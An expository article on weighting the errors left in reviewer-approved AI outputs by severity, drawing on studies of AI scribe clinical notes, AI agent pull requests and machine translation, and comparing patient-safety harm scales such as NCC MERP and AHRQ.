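# Weighting the errors left in accepted AI outputs by how much harm they can do

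## Why a plain count of surviving errors can mislead

Severity weighting scores errors by their consequences. Graders sort errors into ordered levels, such as cosmetic, functional and harmful. They assign each level a number and add up the numbers for all the errors, so a wrong drug dose can outweigh a page of misplaced commas. The translation industry has a shared scheme of this kind, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework (MQM), which reached its tenth anniversary in 2024 (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, 2024).

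The same arithmetic also applies to the AI-drafted work that people now sign, send, merge and publish, because some of the AI's errors go out with it. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff check these drafts well enough might count the errors that get through, but that count can rank a careless reviewer above a careful one.

### A note, a code change and a translation

An AI scribe records a clinic visit and drafts the note, which the physician reads, edits and signs. At UC Davis Health, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes this way in July and August 2024. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), they checked 356 of the drafts and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. An irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer was rated 1, and an improper medication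 dose in the treatment plan was rated 4. The physicians found errors they rated 4 or 5 in 19 of the 356 drafts. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that if a wrong dose reaches the signed note, the next medication list may repeat it.

AI coding agents submit code changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers can merge into the shared code or reject. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged pull requests in which an agent had set out to fix a bug in Python code. Running SonarQube, an automatic code checker, just before and just after each merge showed that the merges had added 1,190 issues. Of these, 1,059 were "code smells", SonarQube's name for code that is awkward to maintain, such as the same string repeated in several places. Only 48 were bugs. Nearly half of the bugs were calls that passed a function the wrong number of arguments,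 which can make a Python program fail when it reaches that line. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 security-related submissions by AI agents and found that maintainers had merged many of those with security flaws.

A translator who post-edits corrects a machine translation against the source text. An error they miss may be a clumsy phrase, or it may be a wrong appointment time or a wrong currency in a contract, both of which Al Sharou and Specia (2022) give as mistranslations that could be catastrophic for the user. The error list in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) has codes for omission and distortion of meaning as well as for accents, capital letters and punctuation, but a plain count adds one for an error of any of these kinds.

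### The terms

An *accepted output* is an AI draft that a person has signed, sent, merged or published, with or without edits. A *draft error* is present in the draft before anyone reviews it, and a *residual error* is still present in the accepted output. An *introduced error* is one the reviewer adds, as when a physician tightens a sentence and drops the word "not". Such an error comes from the physician's editing, not from reliance on the AI. An *omission* is something missing that should be in the output.

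The *survival rate* is the share of draft errors that remain in the accepted output, so calculating it requires both the draft and the accepted output. Taylor and colleagues had the errors in the drafts but did not trace them into the signed notes, and Cynthia and colleagues had the merged code but not the errors that reviewers had already removed, so neither study yields a survival rate. Before-and-after figures do exist for notes made by speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

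*Severity* is how bad an error's consequence is, and a *severity level* is one step on an ordered scale of severity. Fields differ on what kind of consequence counts. *MQM Terminology*, a glossary from the web standards body W3C, defines the level by the error's effect on the usability of the text. The UC Davis physicians rated *potential harm*, the harm an error could plausibly cause if left uncorrected, whether or not any harm followed.

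An error's type does not determine how serious it is. A misplaced comma is usually trivial, but a scoring framework from Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, allows for punctuation errors that critically affect the meaning of a sensitive passage.

*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that should have been corrected or rejected. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behavior from trust, a state of mind that may or may not lead someone to rely on a tool. A physician can distrust an AI scribe and still sign its draft unread at the end of a long day.

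### Where a right-or-wrong measure breaks down

The standard measures of reliance come from experiments in which an AI gives one piece of advice and a person accepts or rejects it. Researchers count how often the person's final answer agrees with the AI's, or how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's. For numerical answers, they can measure how far the person moved towards the AI's figure. *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a research synthesis from Microsoft, describes the corresponding ideal, in which users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.

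That ideal makes sense when the output is a single label, but a clinic note makes many separate statements, most of them true. If one error makes the whole note "incorrect", a physician who signs a note with a stray remark in it has over-relied as much as one who signs a note with the wrong dose. If a note counts as "correct" because nearly all of it is, a physician who signs one with the wrong dose has not over-relied at all. Ibrahim and colleagues also trace the problem to the usual measures, which presume that an output is simply right or wrong, while people working with long texts keep some parts and discard others.

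A yes-or-no verdict on a whole draft also fails to separate minor errors from harmful ones. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to assess whether AI plans and drafts were ready for use. "Ready" is a judgement about the whole document, so someone can get it wrong over a typo or over a false claim.

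Measuring how much of the AI's text people keep requires no verdict on the text, but it doesn't measure the errors left in it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) compared the wording of 47 participants' answers with AI suggestions. The suggestions had been checked for accuracy beforehand, so heavy copying was a sign of influence and could not be a sign of missed mistakes. Edit counts from real work are also hard to interpret. At UC Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 notes completely unedited, but 242 of the 356 checked drafts raised no concern, so many of the unedited notes may not have needed changes.

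*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) argues persuasively that research on student essays should study the different ways students use the tool rather than correctness, because there is no single recommendation to accept and no signal of right or wrong to check it against. The argument doesn't carry over well to the three cases above, because each has a *reference standard*, a trusted record against which someone can check the work: the recording of the visit, the specification of the software, or the source text. A grader with such a record can go through a draft error by error and see which ones the reviewer caught, but still has to decide how to add them up.

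### Severity, frequency and likelihood

A plain count measures only how often errors occur. In the UC Davis drafts, omissions were the most common problem, appearing in 64 notes, while hallucinations (statements the AI had made up) appeared in 41. But at severity levels 4 and 5, hallucinations appeared in 9 notes and omissions in 7. A gap of two notes is too small to base a policy on, but the serious errors did not follow the totals. About one in five notes with hallucinations had a serious one, compared with about one in nine notes with omissions.

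The imbalance is greater in the code study, where bugs made up 4% of the new issues and SonarQube rated 41 of the 48 bugs "blocker", its highest severity. A team could cut its issue count by two fifths by fixing the three most common kinds of code smell and still have every bug. The severity labels need careful interpretation, because SonarQube also rated half of the code smells "critical", one step below blocker, and Cynthia and colleagues warn that the labels may not match the risk in a running system.

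*Likelihood* is the chance that a particular residual error leads to its consequence. A tenfold overdose in a signed note is severe even if a pharmacist would almost certainly query it, because the pharmacist's check lowers the likelihood of harm but not its severity. Existing scales often mix the two. The UC Davis scale runs from "negligible risk" to "serious and imminent risk of harm", and a word like "imminent" can lead physicians to rate how soon or how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be. Cynthia and colleagues record a "risk/probability level" for possible security weaknesses, then describe the ones marked high as "HIGH-severity".

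*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, a paper on medical chatbots, deliberately combines prevalence and severity, giving them equal weight in a score from 0 to 10 for each type of harm. The scores are meant only to rank which harms to tackle first. They are poorly suited to judging a reviewer, because a rare and deadly error can get the same score as a common and mild one.

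### Two reviewers and one draft

In this invented example, an AI scribe drafts a long clinic note with 20 errors. Fourteen are cosmetic, such as misspellings. Five are functional, such as a missing referral date that the next clinician will have to phone to find out. One is harmful, a drug dose ten times too high. Two physicians review identical copies of the draft, and neither adds any errors.

Reviewer A corrects only the fourteen cosmetic errors, and Reviewer B corrects only the other six. A lets through 6 of the 20 errors and B lets through 14, so judged by the plain survival rate, B relied far too much on the AI.

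Suppose each error has a *severity weight* of 1 if it is cosmetic, 5 if functional and 25 if harmful. The errors in the draft then total 14 × 1 + 5 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 64 points. A leaves 25 + 25 = 50 of those points, and B leaves 14. The *severity-weighted survival rate* is the weight of the surviving errors divided by the weight of all the errors in the draft.

| | Cosmetic | Functional | Harmful | Errors left | Survival rate | Points left | Weighted survival rate |
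|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 | – | 64 | – |
| After reviewer A | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 30% | 50 | 78% |
| After reviewer B | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 70% | 14 | 22% |

The judgement reverses. A's note looks clean and carries an overdose. B's looks sloppy and is safe to act on.

Reviewers can catch obvious errors and miss harmful ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", which is easy to notice. A wrong dose is harder to notice because it looks just like a right one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where reviewers easily spot obvious slips in the lines in front of them but often cannot detect subtle errors of logic. It cites a Microsoft finding that only 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect.

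The totals in the table depend on three choices made beforehand. The first was who would identify the 20 errors. At UC Davis, the physician who had held the visit identified them, usually some hours later and without checking the draft against a transcript, so an omission that the physician had also forgotten would not have been counted.

Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. The UC Davis ratings rested on each physician's own judgement, and Lommel and colleagues report that trained linguists disagree about how severe translation errors are and even about where an error begins and ends. Small differences in judgement can reverse the result. If the person checking the invented note misses the overdose and regards the five functional errors as cosmetic, 19 errors of one point each remain in the tally, 5 from A and 14 from B, and B again looks like the more careless one.

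The weights used here, 1, 5 and 25, are the default multipliers for minor, major and severe errors in *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, which tells project managers to fit the scoring to each job. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) uses 50, 150 and 1,500 for its translations. With those weights A still comes out worse, leaving 76% of the points in the note. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, B would come out slightly worse, leaving 14 points of 27 to A's 13.

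## Finding the surviving errors before grading them

The example of the two physicians started from a list of 20 errors. A real draft comes with no such list, so someone has to make one before grading can start. Their method, including the wording of their instructions, can change the number of errors found severalfold.

### Comparing three texts

Finding the surviving errors requires the reference standard, the AI's draft and the accepted output. Comparing the draft with the reference standard gives a list of draft errors, and looking up each one in the accepted output shows what happened to it. The accepted output must also be compared with the reference standard, because the reviewer may have introduced new errors.

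Every error falls into one of four groups. An error is *repaired* if the accepted output gets the point right, *surviving* if it stands unchanged, *altered* if the reviewer changed the passage but the result is still wrong, and *introduced* if the draft had the point right and the accepted output has it wrong. In one consultation from an audit described below, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the AI scribe's draft gave half that dose. The half dose is the only real example in this table.

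| AI draft | Signed note | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mg up to four times a day | 1,000 mg up to four times a day | Repaired |
| 500 mg up to four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day | Surviving |
| 500 mg up to four times a day | 2,000 mg up to four times a day | Altered |
| 1,000 mg up to four times a day | 100 mg up to four times a day | Introduced |

Altered errors need their own rule, since in the third row an attempted correction changed half the dose to double the dose. One workable rule is to count the error as surviving, at its draft severity, which keeps the survival rate from exceeding 100%, and to grade the new version separately when adding up what remains in the signed note.

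The reference standard should be the source itself, not someone's write-up of it. Public collections of practice consultations include notes written by clinicians, but these are unreliable as an answer key. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 of these notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every one. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A grader who trusted those notes would mark an AI draft wrong for including something the clinician had left out.

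### Why editing is a poor guide to repair

Comparing only the draft and the final version takes much less work, because software can do it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the AI drafts of 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine, with the finished text word by word. They counted 1,804 edits: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. They grouped these into 713 passages and read what had changed in each. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the passages and medication in 27%.

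Some of these edits look like corrections, such as when a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Another clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which may only have made a correct statement more exact. Without a recording or transcript to check against, nobody can tell how many of the 713 passages originally contained an error. This kind of comparison also misses any error the clinician did not edit, and those are the errors a severity scale is meant to grade.

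Clinicians also add things that the AI could not have known. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), who all have ties to the AI scribe company Abridge AI, used a language model to split the edits in 30,000 encounters into single-purpose changes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the AI's inputs supported. A clinician might have added a recent lab result, or something a colleague had mentioned in the corridor. Jeong and colleagues worry that a model trained on such edits would learn to make things up. A grader who checked the signed note against the recording alone would wrongly count a true lab result as an introduced error. The grader needs the patient's chart as well, or a separate label for statements that the reference standard can neither confirm nor contradict.

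Other edits have little to do with accuracy. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported more work correcting errors, but also more rewriting to match the norms of their specialty. A heavily edited note may therefore still contain the wrong dose. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) gives a small example from audio description, the narration of a video for people who cannot see it. The AI's draft for an origami video had viewers turn the paper 45 degrees instead of the 90 shown, and only one of 13 editors corrected it.

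### Errors that leave no trace

Reviewers can question an invented fact because it appears on the page. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, contrasts such errors with omissions in legal drafts. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation or a misquoted source. But if the draft misses a controlling precedent, nothing in the text points to the gap, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot fully discharge a lawyer's duty, even in principle.

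The argument is strongest where nobody can list everything a document ought to contain, as with case law. Omissions are easier to find in a note from a clinic visit, because the recording is finite. A grader can list each fact the recording establishes and check whether the note includes it. That still means redoing part of the scribe's job, so Williams's point about cost holds.

Researchers can measure how many errors a search misses by planting errors and checking which ones it finds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it, and ran the papers through language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statement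 that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

Results like these could in theory correct a count of errors. If a search finds only one in ten planted errors of some type, the true number of such errors is perhaps ten times the number found. Litvak points out that the method fails for any type that no system can catch, because there is nothing to multiply. It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, which he did not test. He also did not check how many of the other errors the systems reported were false alarms.

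AI checkers also have trouble spotting omissions in clinical notes, even when they have the transcript. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and asked language models to score both. When the error was an added or altered statement, the models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on how the checker was set up. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

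Rewording the question did not fix this. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check each against the note helped, but not enough to rely on. One version caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones, and another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, and about a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared more than once.

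People may do better than this. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but *For the record* draws on several simulation studies to suggest that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to identify. Until someone settles the matter, it is safer to assume that reading the accepted output alone undercounts omissions.

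### An audit of three commercial scribes

The same team published the most detailed count of scribe errors so far in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026). They audited notes that three commercial AI scribes had written from the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recorded UK primary care consultations with real clinicians and actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40 and seeded 30 of them with details that scribes tend to get wrong. One scribe wrote each note in two formats, bringing the total to 565.

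The team used language models to find and check the errors:

1. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times. Eleven of the readings each looked for one known kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model had rated the importance of each candidate. The team kept the 5,898 with a high or medium rating and dropped the other 7,780.
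3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 verified findings.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified finding. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations during telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the draft recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who later relied on that record might withhold aspirin from the patient during a heart attack.

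The 31.3% depends partly on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43% for the recorded UK consultations and 14% for ten scenarios whose author did not know about the planted traps. The scribes also had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a name or a sex that a real clinic's system would have filled in. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

In a small check, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. But the clinicians also accepted as genuine errors all 13 candidates in the samples that the models had rejected, so they turned down only one item out of 46. Fox and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether nearly every item was a real error or clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are shown.

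No clinician reviewed or signed the notes in this audit, so the 618 findings are errors in drafts, and the audit doesn't show what share of errors survive review. Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluating. They say they used none of their products in the measurements, and they have published their prompts, model versions and findings for others to check. The notes remain private because the scribe companies' terms restrict republication.

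### One error, several findings

The 618 findings count some errors more than once. For example, the audit could record the same false examination in both the reading that looked for false examinations and the open-ended one. To estimate the number of distinct errors, Fox and colleagues had a model group findings that a single correction to the note would resolve, which gave about 265. Grouping findings by the similarity of their descriptions gave between 352 and 529, depending on how similar the descriptions had to be. The double counting does not affect the 31.3%, which counts each note with findings once, however many it has.

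Duplicates can distort a survival rate because some errors have more of them than others. The 93 findings about invented identities covered about 49 errors, while the 42 about invented examinations covered about 13. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two scribes recorded the splint as applied, which led to 11 findings for about two errors.

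Severity weights increase the distortion, because a harmful error worth 25 points contributes 125 if five readings each find it and the duplicates aren't merged. Merging therefore has to come before grading, and "one correction, one error" is a sensible rule for deciding what to merge. Graders also need to decide in advance whether a wrong dose in both the medication list and the plan is one error or two, since a reviewer could fix one and miss the other.

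### The same evidence under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their own strictness had affected the count. They reran Claude Opus 5 on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors, using the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible, or if the model was uncertain. The new one was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

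| Instruction | Candidates verified | Share of candidates | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every candidate that passed the strict test also passed the lenient one. The choice of model also mattered, but less. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 verified 17.8% of the candidates and flagged 54.8% of the notes. Fox and colleagues treat neither standard as the correct one, and the experiment could not show which is. The clinicians' judgments on the 13 rejected candidates they saw were closer to the lenient standard.

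Measured survival rates can mislead if teams check the drafts and the signed notes by different standards. If one team checked the drafts under the lenient instruction and another checked the signed notes under the strict one, the error count would fall from 1,023 to 121 on these figures. The reviewers would appear to have fixed 88% of the errors even if they hadn't changed a word.

Using the same instruction for both versions removes that illusion, but the instruction still affects which kinds of error are counted. Text under the wrong heading passed the strict test 4% of the time and the lenient test 88%. Under the strict standard, the worst scribe's candidates were four and a half times as likely to pass as the best one's. The lenient standard nearly closed that gap and reversed the order of the two worst scribes. The choice of instruction could reverse the ranking of two groups of reviewers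 in the same way.

Strict verification rejects an especially large share of suspected omissions. Across the whole audit, the models verified 24.6% of the candidates for fabricated content and 6.1% of those for omissions. The team had a model re-examine 40 rejected omissions, and in 10 of them the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether that excuses the omission is a policy decision. An allergy that appears only in the middle of the patient's history may not help a pharmacist who looks at the allergy list.

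This helps explain why omissions made up 23% of the verified findings here but 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier audits that relied on human reviewers. The results are closer when counted by note instead of by error, with omissions in 15% of the notes in this audit and 18% of the drafts at UC Davis.

### What the filter does to the severity mix

Fox and colleagues graded the verified findings on three levels. A *critical* error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a *supporting* one makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a *peripheral* one has no plausible consequence. Of the 617 findings with a grade, 476 were critical, 140 were supporting and one was peripheral.

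Of the AI scribe errors that were graded, 77% were critical, but most of the minor errors had been removed before grading. The importance rating removed 7,780 candidates, and nobody has checked how many of those were real errors. Under the strict instruction, the models then had to reject anything clinically immaterial. If one in ten of the removed candidates was a real but minor error, roughly the rate at which the models upheld the rest, the critical share would fall from 77% to about 34%. The grades are also open to argument, since two clinicians who regraded samples of the findings differed from them in opposite directions.

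Dropping minor errors before grading has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. In the two-physician example, 5% of the draft's errors were harmful. Removing the cosmetic errors first raises that share to 17%, although the draft is the same. Reviewer A's weighted survival rate goes from 78% to 100%, and Reviewer B's from 22% to zero.

Filtering can still be reasonable, since an auditor with limited time may care only about errors that could hurt someone and not want to grade thousands of misplaced commas. But the severity mix then describes only the errors that passed the filter, so anyone who publishes it should also report what instruction the graders followed, which errors they dropped before grading, and how many.

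## Harm categories from patient safety and clinical records

Each error on the list now needs a severity rating. Hospitals have long rated their own mistakes this way, and their scales are an obvious source of severity levels for errors in a clinical note. But those scales grade events, and staff filling in an incident report usually know what happened to the patient. A grader reading a signed note sees only the wrong sentence and has to guess who will act on it.

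### Nine categories for medication errors

In 1996 the American National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) recognised the need for a standard way to categorise medication errors. Its index runs from A to I. The table paraphrases the edition in NCC MERP (2022).

| Category | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances arose that could cause an error | No error |
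| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The error reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Error, no harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed an intervention | Error, harm |
| F | Temporary harm that put the patient in hospital or prolonged the stay | Error, harm |
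| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | The patient needed an intervention to stay alive, such as defibrillation | Error, harm |
| I | Death | Error, death |

The Council defines harm as impairment of physical, emotional or psychological function, or of the body's structure, together with any resulting pain. A change of therapy counts as an intervention. An error can be placed in the categories for temporary harm, permanent harm or death if it may have contributed to that outcome, even if it isn't the proven cause.

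A grader can choose the right letter by following a flowchart from NCC MERP (2001), which begins with whether an error actually occurred and whether it reached the patient. Later steps include whether the harm was temporary. These are questions of fact that someone with access to the patient's record can usually answer.

The category letters convert poorly to a numerical scale of harm. A patient whose heart stops and who recovers fully after defibrillation falls under H, one letter above a patient left with permanent damage. Scoring the letters from 1 to 9 would therefore rank the patient who recovered as the worse case. The Council's chart is a circle that gives every category the same area, so it doesn't show how much worse one category is than another. Its colours were also misleading for two decades, with death in green and the category for no error in red, until the revision that NCC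 MERP (2022) announced.

### Harm left after treatment

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) collects reports of all kinds of incidents from hospitals, including falls, surgical mishaps and medication errors. AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023) describes the harm scale for these reports. The person reporting an incident states how much harm remained after staff discovered the problem and tried to limit it. The possible answers are no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm, death and unknown.

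The scale measures what AHRQ calls *residual harm*, which is an injury to a patient. The term is unrelated to *residual error*, which is a fault in a text.

Applying the scale takes judgment even after the event. Hospitals recorded no harm in 47.0% of the 1.66 million incidents that AHRQ analysed, some harm in 27.8% and unknown harm in 25.2%. Reporting is voluntary, so we can't use these shares to estimate how often hospital incidents cause harm, but the share with unknown harm suggests that reporters often cannot tell how an incident turned out.

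Pressure ulcers caused a more basic misunderstanding. An ulcer is itself an injury, yet reporters chose "no harm" for 19,664 of 81,427 ulcers, about 24%. AHRQ thinks they saw no remaining harm because the patient had recovered, but it says the answer should always be at least mild harm. The question asked about the harm left after treatment, so the reporters' reading seems fair, and their grades depended on how the question was worded.

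On some forms, the reporter also forecasts the harm. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?* describes a form used in Oregon on which the reporter judges how much the event is expected to impair the patient's functioning, allowing for the likely effects of treatment. Severe harm is an injury that interferes significantly with functional ability or quality of life. Moderate harm affects them less seriously.

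NHS England's *NRLS Degree of harm FAQs* (2019) defined the degrees of harm in the national incident database of the time by the actual impact on the patient. "Low" harm meant that a patient needed extra observation or minor treatment, "moderate" meant short-term harm that needed further treatment, and "severe" meant permanent or long-term harm. Hospitals could also grade the risk in a separate field. The FAQs ruled out "negligible" as a description of no harm, because reporters chose it both for incidents that had caused harm and for incidents that had not.

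### When nobody has acted on the error yet

One error in the audit described above was a paracetamol dose of 500 mg instead of 1,000 mg. Suppose the clinician signs the draft unchanged and an auditor finds the error a week later, before anyone has relied on the note.

This error is category B under NCC MERP because it has not reached the patient. Any other medication error that had not yet reached the patient, even a tenfold overdose, would also be category B, so the category can't be used to distinguish a careless reviewer from a careful one.

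The error would get no harm grade in AHRQ's system. AHRQ's *Dashboard Information* sorts reports into three kinds. An *incident* reached a patient, whether or not it did harm. A *near miss* did not reach a patient, as when a nurse notices a dispensing error before giving the drug. An *unsafe condition* raises the risk without involving an identifiable patient, such as an out-of-date medicine on a shelf. The half dose is closest to a near miss because it concerns a particular patient, and hospitals record the extent of harm only for incidents. Of the 466,911 medication reports in the 2023 analysis, 153,783 were near misses or unsafe conditions and so had no harm grade.

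It is debatable when an error reaches a patient. AHRQ includes any healthcare circumstance that exposes a patient to harm, and counts a nurse handing over the wrong drug as an incident even if the patient refuses it. A signed note with the wrong dose may already be such a circumstance, particularly if a pharmacy takes its instructions from it. Two careful graders could disagree, with one recording a harm level and the other recording nothing.

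Under a footnote to the NCC MERP index, an error of omission counts as reaching the patient. This makes sense for medication, where an omission usually means a patient did not get a drug. But a sentence missing from a clinical note may affect nobody until a later reader needs it. If graders applied the footnote literally to clinical notes, a missing allergy would start at category C while a false allergy stayed at B, even though either could lead to the wrong treatment.

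To use such a scale on text, graders have to ask which category an error would reach if the next person to use the note acted on it, rather than what actually happened. Category A then does not apply because there is an error, and B does not apply because the question assumes that the error gets through. For the remaining categories, graders must predict outcomes that the index was designed for them to look up, such as whether the patient needed hospital treatment.

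Most harm scales use criteria that someone grading a note can only estimate. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* reviewed 21 existing ways of defining harm and found that 14 used the treatment or other intervention a patient needed, 11 used how long the symptoms lasted, and 11 used how severe the symptoms or loss of function were.

Graders also need a rule for whether to grade an error by its *most likely* result or its *worst plausible* one. The most likely result of a half dose of paracetamol is probably a few days of poorly controlled pain, or nothing at all. The worst plausible result is that a later doctor concludes that paracetamol failed and prescribes a stronger drug with more side effects. If each grader chooses, the grades will mix the two. Grading by the most likely result also brings likelihood back into the grade, so a rare but deadly error may look mild.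 For judging a reviewer, the worst plausible result seems the better choice, as long as "plausible" rules out long chains of bad luck.

### Why not wait for the outcome?

Actual harm is a poor measure of the person who signed the note, even though it is a fact and is what everyone ultimately cares about. Suppose two physicians each sign a note with the same tenfold overdose. A pharmacist queries the first note, and the second patient takes the drug and dies. The first error falls in NCC MERP category B and the second in category I. The categories differ because of the pharmacist, since both physicians made the same oversight and relied on the AI to the same extent.

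Grading potential harm treats the two physicians alike, but nobody can check the grades directly. A grader who assumes that every misspelling could cause a disaster will give scores that are too high, and if the errors are fixed in time, no outcome will correct those scores. Actual outcomes are still the best evidence of whether a team's forecasts are reasonable. If errors that the team grades as harmless keep turning up in incident reports, its scale is wrong.

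The two-field arrangement in the old NHS database suits this well. The potential grade goes in one field on the day of the audit and is used to judge the review. The actual harm goes in the other field if the error later affects a patient. Neither grade should overwrite the other, because changing the potential grade after a bad outcome would punish the reviewer for the pharmacist's failure.

### The type of an error and its consequence

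An error's *type* is what is wrong with the text, such as a wrong dose or a missing symptom, and its *consequence* is what it could do to somebody. Incident reporting systems usually record the two in separate fields. In AHRQ's data, reporters recorded harm in 16.0% of incidents with devices and supplies, 27.0% of medication incidents and 71.3% of pressure ulcers, so the type of event gives some indication of how severe it is likely to be. But they recorded no harm in 47% of medication incidents and unknown harm in 26%, so knowing that an event involved medication is not enough to determine its severity.

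Research on AI scribes often classifies errors by type without rating how much harm they could do. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that clinicians in a large US hospital system left about particular AI-drafted notes. They used software to group the comments by topic and removed the groups unrelated to safety. The largest remaining group, 18.5% of the comments, concerned medication and included both misspelt drug names and incorrect doses. It therefore combined errors that can be harmless, such as a misspelling any pharmacist would recognise, with errors that can kill.

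The other groups follow no single principle. One covers wording and how the note refers to the patient, another formatting, and another sleep medicine. Dai and colleagues think the sleep group largely reflects a single specialist who left many comments. These groups could help a scribe company decide what to fix, but using them as severity levels would be misleading.

The comments also don't reliably show how often errors occur. They cover 467 of 50,123 encounters, and 415 of the 470 physicians left none. Dai and colleagues point out that a physician may correct an error without reporting it. They describe their results as signals that safety problems exist and say that more work is needed to establish how common and severe those problems are.

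Error types are easiest to confuse with levels of harm when a classification has "safety" in its name. In 2025, Hose and colleagues published a preliminary *patient safety classification system* for generative AI. The name describes the system's purpose, but its four classes do not rank errors by harm. One class is omission, which can mean leaving out anything from a patient's remark about the weather to a penicillin allergy.

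Biro and colleagues (2025) used these classes in developing and validating an instrument to assess the accuracy and safety of scribes. Resident physicians read scripted encounters to two commercial products, and reviewers sorted the 127 errors into the four classes. According to Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. A hospital can't tell from these shares which product is safer, because the one with the higher share might be leaving out small talk, while the other might be dropping fewer but more important facts.

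A shared set of error types is still useful. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, call the instrument from Biro and colleagues an essential foundation, because without standard measurement nobody can compare products or track them over time. They add that the early results include some errors with implications for patient safety. Those implications need a grade separate from the error type.

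Errors can also be assigned the wrong type. Fox and colleagues cite a test in a regulatory sandbox run by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, in which a language model assessed AI-written summaries of radiology findings. The model treated missing content as unsupported content, while radiologists distinguished the two. If a team assigned severity by type, with a fixed grade for unsupported statements, such a mistake would carry over into the score.

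### Scales made for AI-written notes

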